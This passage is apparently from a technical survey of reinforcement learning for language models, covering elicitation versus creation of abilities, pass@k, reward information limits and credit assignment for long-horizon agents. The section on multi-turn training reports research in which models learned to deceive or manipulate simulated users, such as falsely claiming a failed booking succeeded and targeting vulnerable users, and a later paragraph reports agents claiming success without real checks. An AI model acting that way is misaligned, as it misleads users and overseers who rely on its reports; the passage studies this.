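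On this definition, though, almost nothing could count as a new ability. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so even an untrained network would be "able" to prove every theorem. If it picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would write a particular 100-token proof about once in $10^{500}$ attempts.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more useful criterion based on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours already in this set more reliable, while creation adds new ones.

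A researcher could apply the criterion by fixing a budget in advance, such as 10,000 attempts per problem, and recording which problems the base model solves. Training elicits an ability if it makes the model reliable on one of these problems, and creates one, relative to that budget, if the trained model solves a problem that the base model failed 10,000 times. Those failures do not show that the base model's chance of success was zero. A model with a true success rate of 3 in 10,000 would fail every attempt in about 5% of such tests, so the failures are good evidence only that the rate is below that. A rate of one in a billion would be indistinguishable from zero in this test, but also in a training run that samples a few million replies.

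Performance can jump suddenly even when reinforcement learning only brings out an ability the base model already has. Suppose the reference model uses the correct method once in 1,000 attempts, and that method earns 1 point more than the alternatives. The ideal policy uses the method 13% of the time with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Yet the base model would have produced the method within a few thousand attempts.

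Li and Liu also argue that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can teach a model something it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to a reference model may only amplify what it already does. They therefore reject the common view that models imitate in supervised fine-tuning and discover new behavior in reinforcement learning. A fair test would compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the base model's own successful attempts, selected by the same checker that supplies the reward.

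### Pass@k

Researchers usually measure what a model can reach with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. With a success rate of one in 10,000, pass@256 is only 2.5%. In practice, researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

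$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. With one success in four attempts, half of the possible pairs don't include the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

One model can score much higher than another at pass@1 and lower at large $k$. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, and training produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 60% at every $k$. The base model scores 10% at $k=1$, overtakes the trained model at $k=9$, and reaches 99.9% at $k=64$. Training has made the model six times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

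When $k$ is large, guessing can also produce a high pass@$k$. On a four-option question, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. In mathematics, researchers can reduce this problem by reading some of the successful attempts to check that the reasoning supports the answer.

### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models did much better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. The researchers concluded that the base models could already produce all the reasoning paths the trained models used. They also found problems that the base models sometimes solved but the trained models no longer did.

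By Li and Liu's criterion, these runs elicited existing abilities. They also narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. But a base model that is right once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who needs one answer, unless an easy check can identify the correct one.

On long tasks, training that makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do can also give it a new ability. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, each of which must succeed, and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the job about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the job 61% of the time. A researcher who gave each model 1,000 attempts would almost certainly find that only the trained model could complete the job, even though the base model could usually do each step. These figures are only an illustration, because real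 agents can sometimes recover from mistakes and their errors are not independent. But training can appear either to create an ability or to bring one out, depending on whether the researcher tests whole tasks or single steps.

### Longer and earlier training

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they studied were too short. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The researchers kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty no longer tied the policy to its starting point. They reported that the trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt.

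*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed well ahead of their base models as $k$ grew, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-weight model shrank. But the tests stopped at 16 attempts. A base model with a 1% success rate has a pass@16 of just 15%, so a lead at 16 attempts doesn't show whether the trained model would still be ahead at 256.

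Another reply concerns when reinforcement learning begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saving copies during training. They then trained the copies on mathematics by reinforcement learning, by supervised fine-tuning, or by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the final answer.

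Reinforcement learning helped as early as 4 billion tokens into pre-training, when it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%. The 18% comes only from successful runs, and some runs on the earliest copies of the model did not improve. From about 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone matched the two-stage recipe on this test, although the model had seen no worked solutions in post-training.

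The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@32 depended on whether supervised fine-tuning came first. Applied directly to the base model, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the model could solve more questions within 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. This second pattern is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues had described. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so there was less left to discover during reinforcement learning.

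The results could be compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. Modern base models are often pre-trained on many worked solutions, which may leave them in a similar state to Bansal's fine-tuned copies. The expansion was also measured at 32 attempts, and the untrained copies might have caught up given several hundred.

Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. A larger model with 4 billion weights started from a higher score but improved no more than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pre-training made the gains much larger. Across the experiments, models with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher one afterwards. So even where reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve, the size of the expansion depended heavily on its pre-training data.

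Diverse examples could further expand the range of problems a model can solve. Supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse than reinforcement learning at pass@1, but fine-tuning alone on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, beat reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32.

### Combining component skills

A model could also learn a new combination of skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by teaching a model single functions such as $f$ and $g$ while withholding the combination $f(g(x))$. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning then taught their model the missing combination, and that the model could apply it in new settings.

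Qu proposes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how often the base model already produces complete solutions and whether it has the component skills. If the model has the skills and already produces complete solutions, training makes those solutions more frequent. If it has the skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so. If it lacks some of the skills, Qu suggests that developers first supply them through further pre-training or supervised examples.

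Qu tested the proposal on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem mixed two to four operations. Qu prepared models with different amounts of supervised training, then gave each the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only for fully correct work. Each cell in the table shows pass@64 before reinforcement learning, followed by pass@1 afterwards.

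| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

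The three models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, but two of them still learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Those two never solved a mixed problem in testing, so they probably produced few or no correct solutions for the reward to strengthen. The third model, Gemma, had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning, according to its training logs. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to raise its success rate on the test problems from no observed success to about 48%.

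In several cells, the trained model does better with one attempt than its predecessor did with 64. Within that limit of 64 attempts, reinforcement learning created an ability. But it needed some initial successes to reinforce, and 100 mixed examples were often enough to provide them.

The experiment supports the first property better than the second. Models that learned F and then trained on 300 mixed examples almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions. The test of component skills therefore missed a skill that the models had in context. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring component skills predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions does. Listing the component skills of a real task, such as repairing a software project, would also be much harder than listing those of a puzzle with two operations.

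### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how much harder learning can be when the base model lacks a good starting point. In their setting, each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, and the outcome reward depends only on whether the whole response is correct.

If the base model produces the correct response with probability $\alpha$, the number of reward checks that training needs grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. At a success rate of 1%, a correct response turns up about once in 100 attempts, so training needs relatively few checks. If the base model does no better than random guessing, $\alpha$ is $1/V^N$ for a response of $N$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of size $V$, and the number of checks can grow exponentially with $N$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier,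 and prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that learns from outcome rewards can avoid it.

A process reward, which evaluates each step, can avoid the exponential number of checks. Suppose a combination lock has 20 wheels with ten digits each. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may need $10^{20}$ attempts, but someone who hears a click at each correct digit needs at most 200. In the theorem, a process reward similarly reduces the number of checks from about $V^N$ to about $N \times V$, ignoring factors for accuracy and the difficulty of the problem.

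The researchers also ran an experiment with a vocabulary of 32 and responses of 128 tokens, for which $V^N$ is about $10^{193}$ and $N \times V$ is 4,096. The base model gave the correct response a probability below one in a trillion for 4 of the 32 types of prompt. After 4,000 training steps with outcome rewards, the model had made no progress on any of these four types. With process rewards, its average success on them improved.

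The proofs cover a much simpler system than a real language model. Training adjusts only a final linear layer, and each prompt has exactly one acceptable string of tokens, whereas a mathematics problem has many correct solutions. A real model may also learn things from easier problems that help with harder ones. The worst case does not rule this out, and in Qu's experiment Gemma's learning spread from a few successes. The process rewards were also perfectly accurate. In practice, developers need a way to recognise a good partial solution, which is difficult when nobody knows the answer.

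Developers already choose problems with this in mind. Lambert reports that in many training recipes, they sample the model on each problem beforehand and keep the problems it solves about 20% to 80% of the time. He also cites several sources suggesting that reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards. Bansal and colleagues' results indicate that how capable the base model must be depends on the task, since even a small, barely trained model could improve at grade-school arithmetic.

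### One bit per episode

The barrier has a counterpart in the amount of information that rewards supply. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.72 bits at 20% or 80%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. The model learns little from a result the trainer could have predicted, which is another reason to choose problems of medium difficulty.

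*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) uses this limit to estimate how much a model can absorb. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, so its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

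Pre-training supplies far more information than reinforcement learning, because every token provides a signal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 can store about 3 bits for each of its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, or about 30 trillion bits in total. That is more than five million times the limit for R1-Zero. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the two figures are for different models and the GPT-4 figure is an estimate of capacity.

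The argument led Thinking Machines to predict that reinforcement learning would need to change very little in a network. The company tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. At the smallest setting, LoRA trains 3 million numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the model's 8 billion weights. This matched the accuracy of training all the weights on two sets of mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, small corrections fell behind full training when they ran out of capacity. These results are expected if rewards supply much less information than text, but they do not show that training used close to the full bit from each attempt.

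RLHF has a similar limit, although a reward model's score can take many values. All the information in the scores about raters' preferences comes from the raters' comparisons and the reward model's pre-training. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine replies for each of 33,000 prompts. Nine replies can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so each ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, and all the rankings together carry at most about 610,000 bits.

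*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks why reinforcement learning works so well when a single reward follows hundreds of thousands of tokens. Part of the answer is that selecting something takes far less information than describing it. If a base model uses a careful way of checking its work once in a million attempts, singling out that habit takes about 20 bits, while writing it out from nothing would take many more. One such habit can then improve the answers to thousands of different problems.

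Facts are different, because each one has to be learned separately. A model that has never seen a certain seven-digit telephone number would need about ten million guesses to find it, and would learn only that number from succeeding. A single sentence of training text could supply it. This is why models learn facts mainly in pre-training, while reinforcement learning mostly selects how they use them. The division is not strict, because intermediate rewards supply more than one bit per episode, and enough episodes can teach a great deal. The Atari programs learned without pre-training, but they could play very many games and received points along the way. On tasks that last for hours, each episode takes a lot of compute, and rewards may be rare.

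### Agents that read during a task

The one-bit limit applies to the reward, but an agent also receives information from its environment. A web page, an error message or a program's source code can add thousands of tokens to an episode. The agent can use this information immediately, without any change to its weights.

Suppose an agent has to report an eight-digit invoice number from a file created yesterday. Pre-training could not have supplied the number, and the chance of guessing it is one in 100 million, but the agent can copy it if it opens the file. Even if the agent does so in only one attempt in ten at first, reinforcement learning can make it open the file more often. The same habit then works for every later invoice. The agent can now report facts that its base model never had, even though training didn't teach it those facts.

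An agent can look up facts that pre-training didn't supply, but it still relies mostly on pre-training to know what to search for, understand what it finds and notice when a source is unreliable. It can use what it reads only while that information is in the text the model is processing or in notes the agent can reopen, unless later training adds it to the weights.

Li and Liu list tools and interaction among the ways to expand what a model can do, because they can introduce information the base model lacks. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it with an experiment. To test it, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, files and number of attempts as the trained agent. Suppose the task is to open a file and report a number in it. If the base model sometimes succeeded, reinforcement learning would have made an existing ability reliable, and the new information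 would have come from the file. If it never succeeded in those attempts, researchers could supply the first few steps of a successful attempt and see whether it could finish. That would help show whether it lacked a necessary skill or only failed to combine the skills it had.

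## Horizon: from scoring one reply to training on tasks that last hours

An agent that opens files, runs programs and reads the results may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. Reinforcement learning can teach it to take an early step for the sake of a later one only if the reward covers both. One meaning of "horizon" is the span that the reward covers.

### Four meanings of horizon

The simplest measure of horizon is the length of a reply in tokens. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training assigns credit, puts a typical reply in early RLHF at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a competition mathematics problem, but it still writes them in one go, without receiving any outside input along the way.

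For agents, horizon usually means the number of turns, where a turn is one action followed by one response from the environment. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software projects, attempts averaged about 64 turns. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Alibaba on much longer tasks, software projects in which a single attempt lasts for hours.

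| Kind of training | Tokens per episode | Turns per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF on single replies | about 500 | 1 |
| Reasoning with verifiable rewards | 500 to over 30,000 | 1 |
| Agents with tools | 100,000 to over 500,000 | 10 to over 100 |
| Alibaba's software projects | around 1 million | hundreds |

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap* against confusing the number of steps a task requires with a model's context length, which is how many tokens it can take in at once, or with memory, which is whether information lasts from one step or session to the next. A model with a short context can complete a long task if software keeps condensing the agent's notes. Even a very long context doesn't give a model lasting memory if every session starts blank.

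Horizon can also mean the time a skilled person would need for the task, and the published "time horizons" of current models use this definition. That time is only loosely related to the number of turns. A model might need one turn to write a proof that would take a mathematician a week, and 50 turns to fill in a web form that takes a clerk ten minutes.

Finally, an action can have effects after the episode ends. A coding agent may write a program that passes every test today but that nobody can extend next month. If the program is scored today, the agent earns the same reward as for one that is easy to extend. Lengthening an episode from one minute to three hours lets the reward reflect more of an action's consequences, but still not those that occur after scoring.

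### Whether RLHF is myopic

Ordinary RLHF trains a model to choose words for their effect on the rest of the reply. The reward model scores the finished text, and training uses that score to adjust the probability of every token, so the model is rewarded for an opening sentence that makes a good ending possible. Pre-training doesn't reward words for what they lead to, because the training text already fixes what comes next.

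Single-reply training gives a reply no credit for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Suppose the model can answer the self-employed person who asked about her home office with either a confident guess or a question about her circumstances. An observer rates every reply from 0 to 3. The guess gets 1.0, but she has to correct it, and the next reply gets 0.8, for a total of 1.8. The question gets only 0.4, but the next reply fits her case and gets 2.0, for a total of 2.4. Single-reply training uses only the first ratings, so it teaches the model to guess, even though asking leads to the higher total. The prompts also come from a fixed collection, so a reply in training doesn't affect what the user writes next.

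Some people therefore call RLHF myopic. If a flattering answer brings a user back the next day, the model gets no reward for the return visit, so training doesn't directly push it to seek one. For a similar reason, Schulman thought ordinary RLHF was very safe.

There are several objections to the label. A rater may mark down the guess because she foresees the trouble it will cause. Her rating then includes a forecast, and the policy learns to write replies that suit the longer term, as far as raters can judge it. Base models have also learned from text by people who plan ahead, and scoring single replies does not remove what they learned. Finally, if a company released whichever version kept users coming back, it would be selecting for effects that no single training reward had covered.

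These arguments are compatible because "myopic" can describe either the training signal or the resulting model. The signal in single-reply training is myopic, since a reply gets no credit for its effect on later turns. The trained model may still take later turns into account, but it could not have learned by trial and error how to steer a conversation, because its training never included users' responses to the replies it tried.

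### Scoring whole conversations

Shani and colleagues (2024) removed that limit in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They trained on preferences between two complete conversations, so training could reward a good early question for leading to a better answer later. In their main test, a teacher agent guided a simulated student through a topic, and their method outperformed the RLHF baselines. In another environment, which had an explicit reward, training on comparisons of conversations did as well as training on the reward, although a comparison carries less information.

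The method also looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average in direct comparisons, rather than giving each conversation a single score. It can therefore handle preferences that run in a cycle, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot.

When the reward depends on the user's later reaction, a model can raise it by changing the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so brought better feedback. For example, a booking assistant could earn a good rating by claiming that a failed booking had gone through.

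When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would see, on average, two with vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

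The users were simulated, so these experiments don't establish how often real users would reward such behaviour. They also don't show that the models had a goal beyond the rating, since nothing after the rating affected training. They do show that a model can learn, without anyone intending it, to treat different users differently when feedback is the only reward.

Later work has drawn rewards from real conversations while a model is in use. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a system from Princeton University that evaluates each action by what follows it. For example, if the user asks the same question again, the previous answer probably failed. An evaluation model classifies the action as good, bad or neutral, and this rating becomes the reward. A user may also explain what the model should have done differently, as in "You should have checked the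 file first". The system gives such remarks as hints to a copy of the model, then trains the original towards the probabilities that the copy assigns to each token.

This extends the horizon by one message. It would help with the home-office question, because a user who gets a wrong guess may well complain in her next message. But if she believes the guess and thanks the model, the reward is still wrong.

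### Why long tasks are hard to learn

Suppose a task takes 500 steps, any mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7%. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task and learns nothing if all of them fail. The chance that a group of 64 contains at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0066)^{64} \approx 0.34$$

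Every attempt fails in about two out of three groups. If each attempt takes two hours, each of these groups uses 128 hours of agent time.

A group with one success gives a useful but crude training signal. The successful attempt has an advantage of 7.9, and each failure has an advantage of −0.13. A typical failed attempt contains five mistakes and 495 correct steps, but training makes all 500 steps slightly less likely.

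These errors average out over enough attempts, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose that reading the documentation first raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 51%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher who saw only the final results would need about 39,000 attempts where the agent read the documentation first and another 39,000 where it didn't to detect the difference.

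The assumption that any mistake ruins the task is too pessimistic for many jobs. If the agent noticed and fixed nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 1,000 would leave an uncorrected mistake, and the agent would complete the 500-step task 61% of the time. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as learning to make fewer mistakes.

Agents often fail to notice their mistakes, though. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave nine leading models chains of software tasks in which each step built on the agent's own earlier code. The models often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole chain. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

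### Making success more common

The most direct remedy is to start from a more capable model. If the agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it completes the 500-step task in 8% of attempts, and 99.6% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success, compared with about a third at twice the error rate. A developer using the same algorithm could therefore see almost no progress with one model and rapid progress with a slightly better one.

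Another remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easier tasks and moves on to harder ones. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 50-step tasks more often than not, so most groups contain both successes and failures. If training on these tasks raises its reliability to 99.9%, it completes 500-step tasks about as often and can train on those. Developers can also start the agent near the end of a long task, from a saved state with 50 steps to go, and move the starting point back as it improves.

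A curriculum works only if the short tasks teach skills that the long ones need. An agent trained on ten-minute tasks can practise running tests, but it may never need to recall a decision it made three hours earlier. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence that skills carry over. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a model improved by more than 14 percentage points on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of software projects that take hours to build. The training included no similar tasks. That gain is only four more tasks solved and is not statistically significant by itself. On Terminal-Bench 4, a harder set of command-line tasks, the model went from solving none of the 66 tasks to solving five, which is significant. The results fit Schulman's 2024 suggestion that training might not have to last as long as the tasks.

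Developers can also reward partial success. Suppose no attempt in a group produces a working program, but one passes 70% of the tests and another 40%. Both get zero under a pass-or-fail reward, but a graded reward gives the better attempt a positive advantage. Wang and colleagues do this for attempts that run out of time, scoring the work the agent left behind. They point out that giving every unfinished attempt the same failing score would hide differences in progress.

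### Credit for single turns

A graded result still gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for estimating how much each tool call contributed. The method applies to questions with a known answer, such as those that require a long search through documents.

The method uses a frozen copy of the model from before training. After each tool call, this copy receives everything the agent has done and read so far, and the training program computes the average log probability it gives to the tokens of the correct answer. A page that contains decisive evidence should make the correct answer much more probable. Let $d_k$ be this log probability after $k$ calls with its sign reversed, plus a small constant. It measures how far the agent still is from the answer, and the credit for the next call is

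$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

The credit is positive if the call brings the answer closer and negative if it moves the agent away from it. For example:

| Tool call | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches for a person's birthplace | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| Opens the right page | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Repeats an earlier search | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Opens a misleading page | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.69 |
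| Returns to the right page | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

The total is 1.61, which equals $\log(4.0/0.8)$, because the intermediate gaps cancel. An agent therefore cannot earn extra credit by moving away from the answer and coming back. The logarithm also gives more credit for the same reduction when the agent is close to the answer, because going from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the remaining gap, while going from 5.1 to 5.0 shrinks it by only about 2%.

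A search often returns only a list of links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next few calls, with later calls counting for less. This loses the exact cancellation but credits useful preparation. They add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, which depends on whether the final answer was correct. If every attempt in a group fails, the GRPO advantage is zero but the turn credits generally are not, so the agent can still learn from the group.

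On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 7.2 to 35.6, and that of a model with 30 billion from 8.4 to 42.6. Neither model had supervised training on searches first. These gains come from the whole training run, including the reward for correct answers, so they do not measure the effect of turn-level credit alone. But Tao and colleagues report that the models began to improve earlier and levelled off sooner with turn-level credit.

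The method needs a short correct answer to predict. A software project has many acceptable versions, so no single text could serve as the answer. The credit is also only an estimate of usefulness, since a page that mentions the right name for an unrelated reason could make the answer more probable without supporting it. Zhang cautions that such estimates, which come from a model's predictions, should be checked against what happens when the agent takes a different action.

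### Comparing attempts at the same task

Comparing several attempts that start from the same point also gives evidence about which actions helped. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) applied this idea to AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates through programming commands. Its method, LOOP, is a version of PPO with no value network. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of $1 - 1/7$, or 0.86, and each failure has an advantage of $0 - 2/7$, or −0.29.

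A 32-billion-weight agent trained with LOOP beat an agent based on OpenAI's much larger o1 model by nine percentage points, or 15% in relative terms, which implies success rates of roughly 70% and 60%. The trained agent had practised in AppWorld and o1 had not, so the comparison mainly shows how much practice in the right environment can make up for a model's smaller size. The agent learned to consult the documentation, make fewer unfounded assumptions and recover from setbacks. These habits are useful in many tasks, and the agent learned them without separate rewards.

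LOOP gives every action in an attempt the same credit. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) varies the credit by comparing attempts. Its agent writes a summary whenever its history becomes too long, and cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. The training method then compares these turns with similar ones in other attempts at the same question. A cited turn gets extra credit if it also appears in other successes but in no failures, and it can get an extra penalty if only failures cite it. If both successes and failures cite it, it gets no extra weight. Without this check, a model could get extra credit for every turn by citing them all.

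In one of their examples, the task is to find when Catherine, a saint associated with Franco Silva's birthplace, died. The model finds the right date when it first looks up Silva's birthplace, but not when it searches for Silva's obituary. A search for the birthplace therefore earns more credit than it would from its attempt alone.

The method raised BrowseComp-Plus scores by 37.0 percentage points for a model with 8 billion weights and by 36.2 points for one with 32 billion. The best competing reinforcement learning methods scored 8.5 and 5.6 points lower, respectively. For the smaller model, other methods, some of which also adjust credit by turn, could therefore achieve more than three quarters of the gain. The test had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently to the result, which is doubtful when a search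 is useful only because the agent later opens the right link.

### Attempts that last for hours

Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's models to build a complete software repository from a written description. With a 122-billion-weight model, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average. Each training step used 512 attempts, 16 for each of 32 descriptions. The 48 steps therefore took about 24,600 attempts and more than five years of agent time, most of it running in parallel.

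Much of their paper is about keeping processors busy. GRPO cannot compare a group until its last attempt has finished, and the slowest of 16 attempts took about three hours on average. Processors reserved for training would be idle until then, and those running agents would become idle as attempts ended. QwenGyre moves processors between the two jobs without interrupting any agent. With Alibaba's largest model, which has 2.4 trillion weights, 48 training steps took 75 hours, compared with 91 and 135 hours for two standard arrangements.

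An attempt this long splits into several branches of text. When the history gets too long, the software around the model replaces it with a summary, and the main agent may hand parts of the job to sub-agents with their own histories. QwenGyre reconstructs these branches and trains on at most five per attempt, giving priority to the main agent's work. It counts shared passages only once. Every selected branch gets the advantage of the whole attempt, so the credit is as coarse as in ordinary GRPO.

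Even so, the largest model's score on NL2RepoBench, a test of this kind of work, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. This suggests that coarse credit can be enough for tasks lasting hours when the starting model is already good at them and the reward counts partial success. In 38% of the larger model's groups with complete records, the longest attempt used its whole time budget, so the training did not cover what the agent might have done with more time.

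### Replay and sessions without resets

All these comparisons require many attempts from the same starting point. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls a domain "grindable" if developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always starts and responds the same way. Coding is grindable because a thousand agents can each have an identical copy of a project. Shopping on Amazon is easy to verify but hard to grind, since the company would detect and block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. The essay suggests this is one reason progress has been slower in operating computers than in coding. Developers can build copies of common websites, but this takes a lot of work.

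Comparing agents can reward luck if they don't have identical starting points. If eight agents try to buy the last pair of shoes in a shop, only one can succeed, even if they all do the same thing. GRPO would give the fastest agent a large positive advantage and penalise the others.

Replay also makes it possible to measure the credit of a single action. Zhang defines it as the difference between two averages:

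$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a']$$

Here $s$ is the complete state before the action, $a$ is the action the agent took, and $a'$ is a specified alternative. A researcher restores the state, tries both actions, and lets the same policy continue each time. If 60% of continuations succeed after the agent reads an error log and 20% succeed after it guesses at the fault, reading the log has a credit of 0.4.

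Records of past attempts cannot always replace this experiment. Suppose an agent restarted a server in half of its attempts and left it alone in the other half, and every attempt succeeded. Restarting might always work, while leaving the server alone would have failed in the attempts where the agent restarted it. Or leaving it alone might always work, while restarting would have failed in the other attempts. If the records omit whatever distinguished the two sets of attempts, they fit both explanations, so we cannot tell from them which action is better. Zhang proves a general version of this. Restoring only the text of a conversation does not avoid this problem, because files, websites and running programs also have states.

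Complete resets can be slow or impossible. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) notes that restoring a phone's system takes several minutes, so its developers usually return to the home screen between episodes instead. Files and copied text can remain on the phone, and resetting the phone can't remove a post on social media. The developers consider these leftovers useful preparation for the real world. They still reset the phones fully from time to time, because accumulated changes could otherwise make some tasks trivial.

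Users often want agents to continue from earlier work. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a study in which Froger and colleagues turned two established tests into sequences of tasks, with history, files and earlier errors carried forward. They found that agents became less reliable. Voss reports that training agents on whole sequences made them more reliable and that the improvement carried over to kinds of tasks outside the training, but his article gives no figures for either effect.

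Keeping earlier work can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents on research tasks, with and without material they had kept from earlier tasks. All five generally reached good solutions sooner with this material, although the size and duration of the advantage varied widely. Old notes presumably help an agent when they are correct and relevant, but hurt it when they contain mistakes it no longer checks for.

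Training on sequences of tasks changes what the reward covers. If each task is its own episode, an agent loses no reward by leaving a mess that will slow it down in the next task. If the whole sequence is one episode and later results count towards earlier actions, tidying up can earn reward. Developers choose where episodes end, and that choice can determine whether training rewards an action for its effects on later tasks. Treating the sequence as one episode also gives agents a reason to prepare for later tasks, which is useful in a long project but less welcome if the user never asked for the preparation.

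### Where the reward comes from

Much of the machinery of RLHF remains in these systems, but the source of the score has changed.

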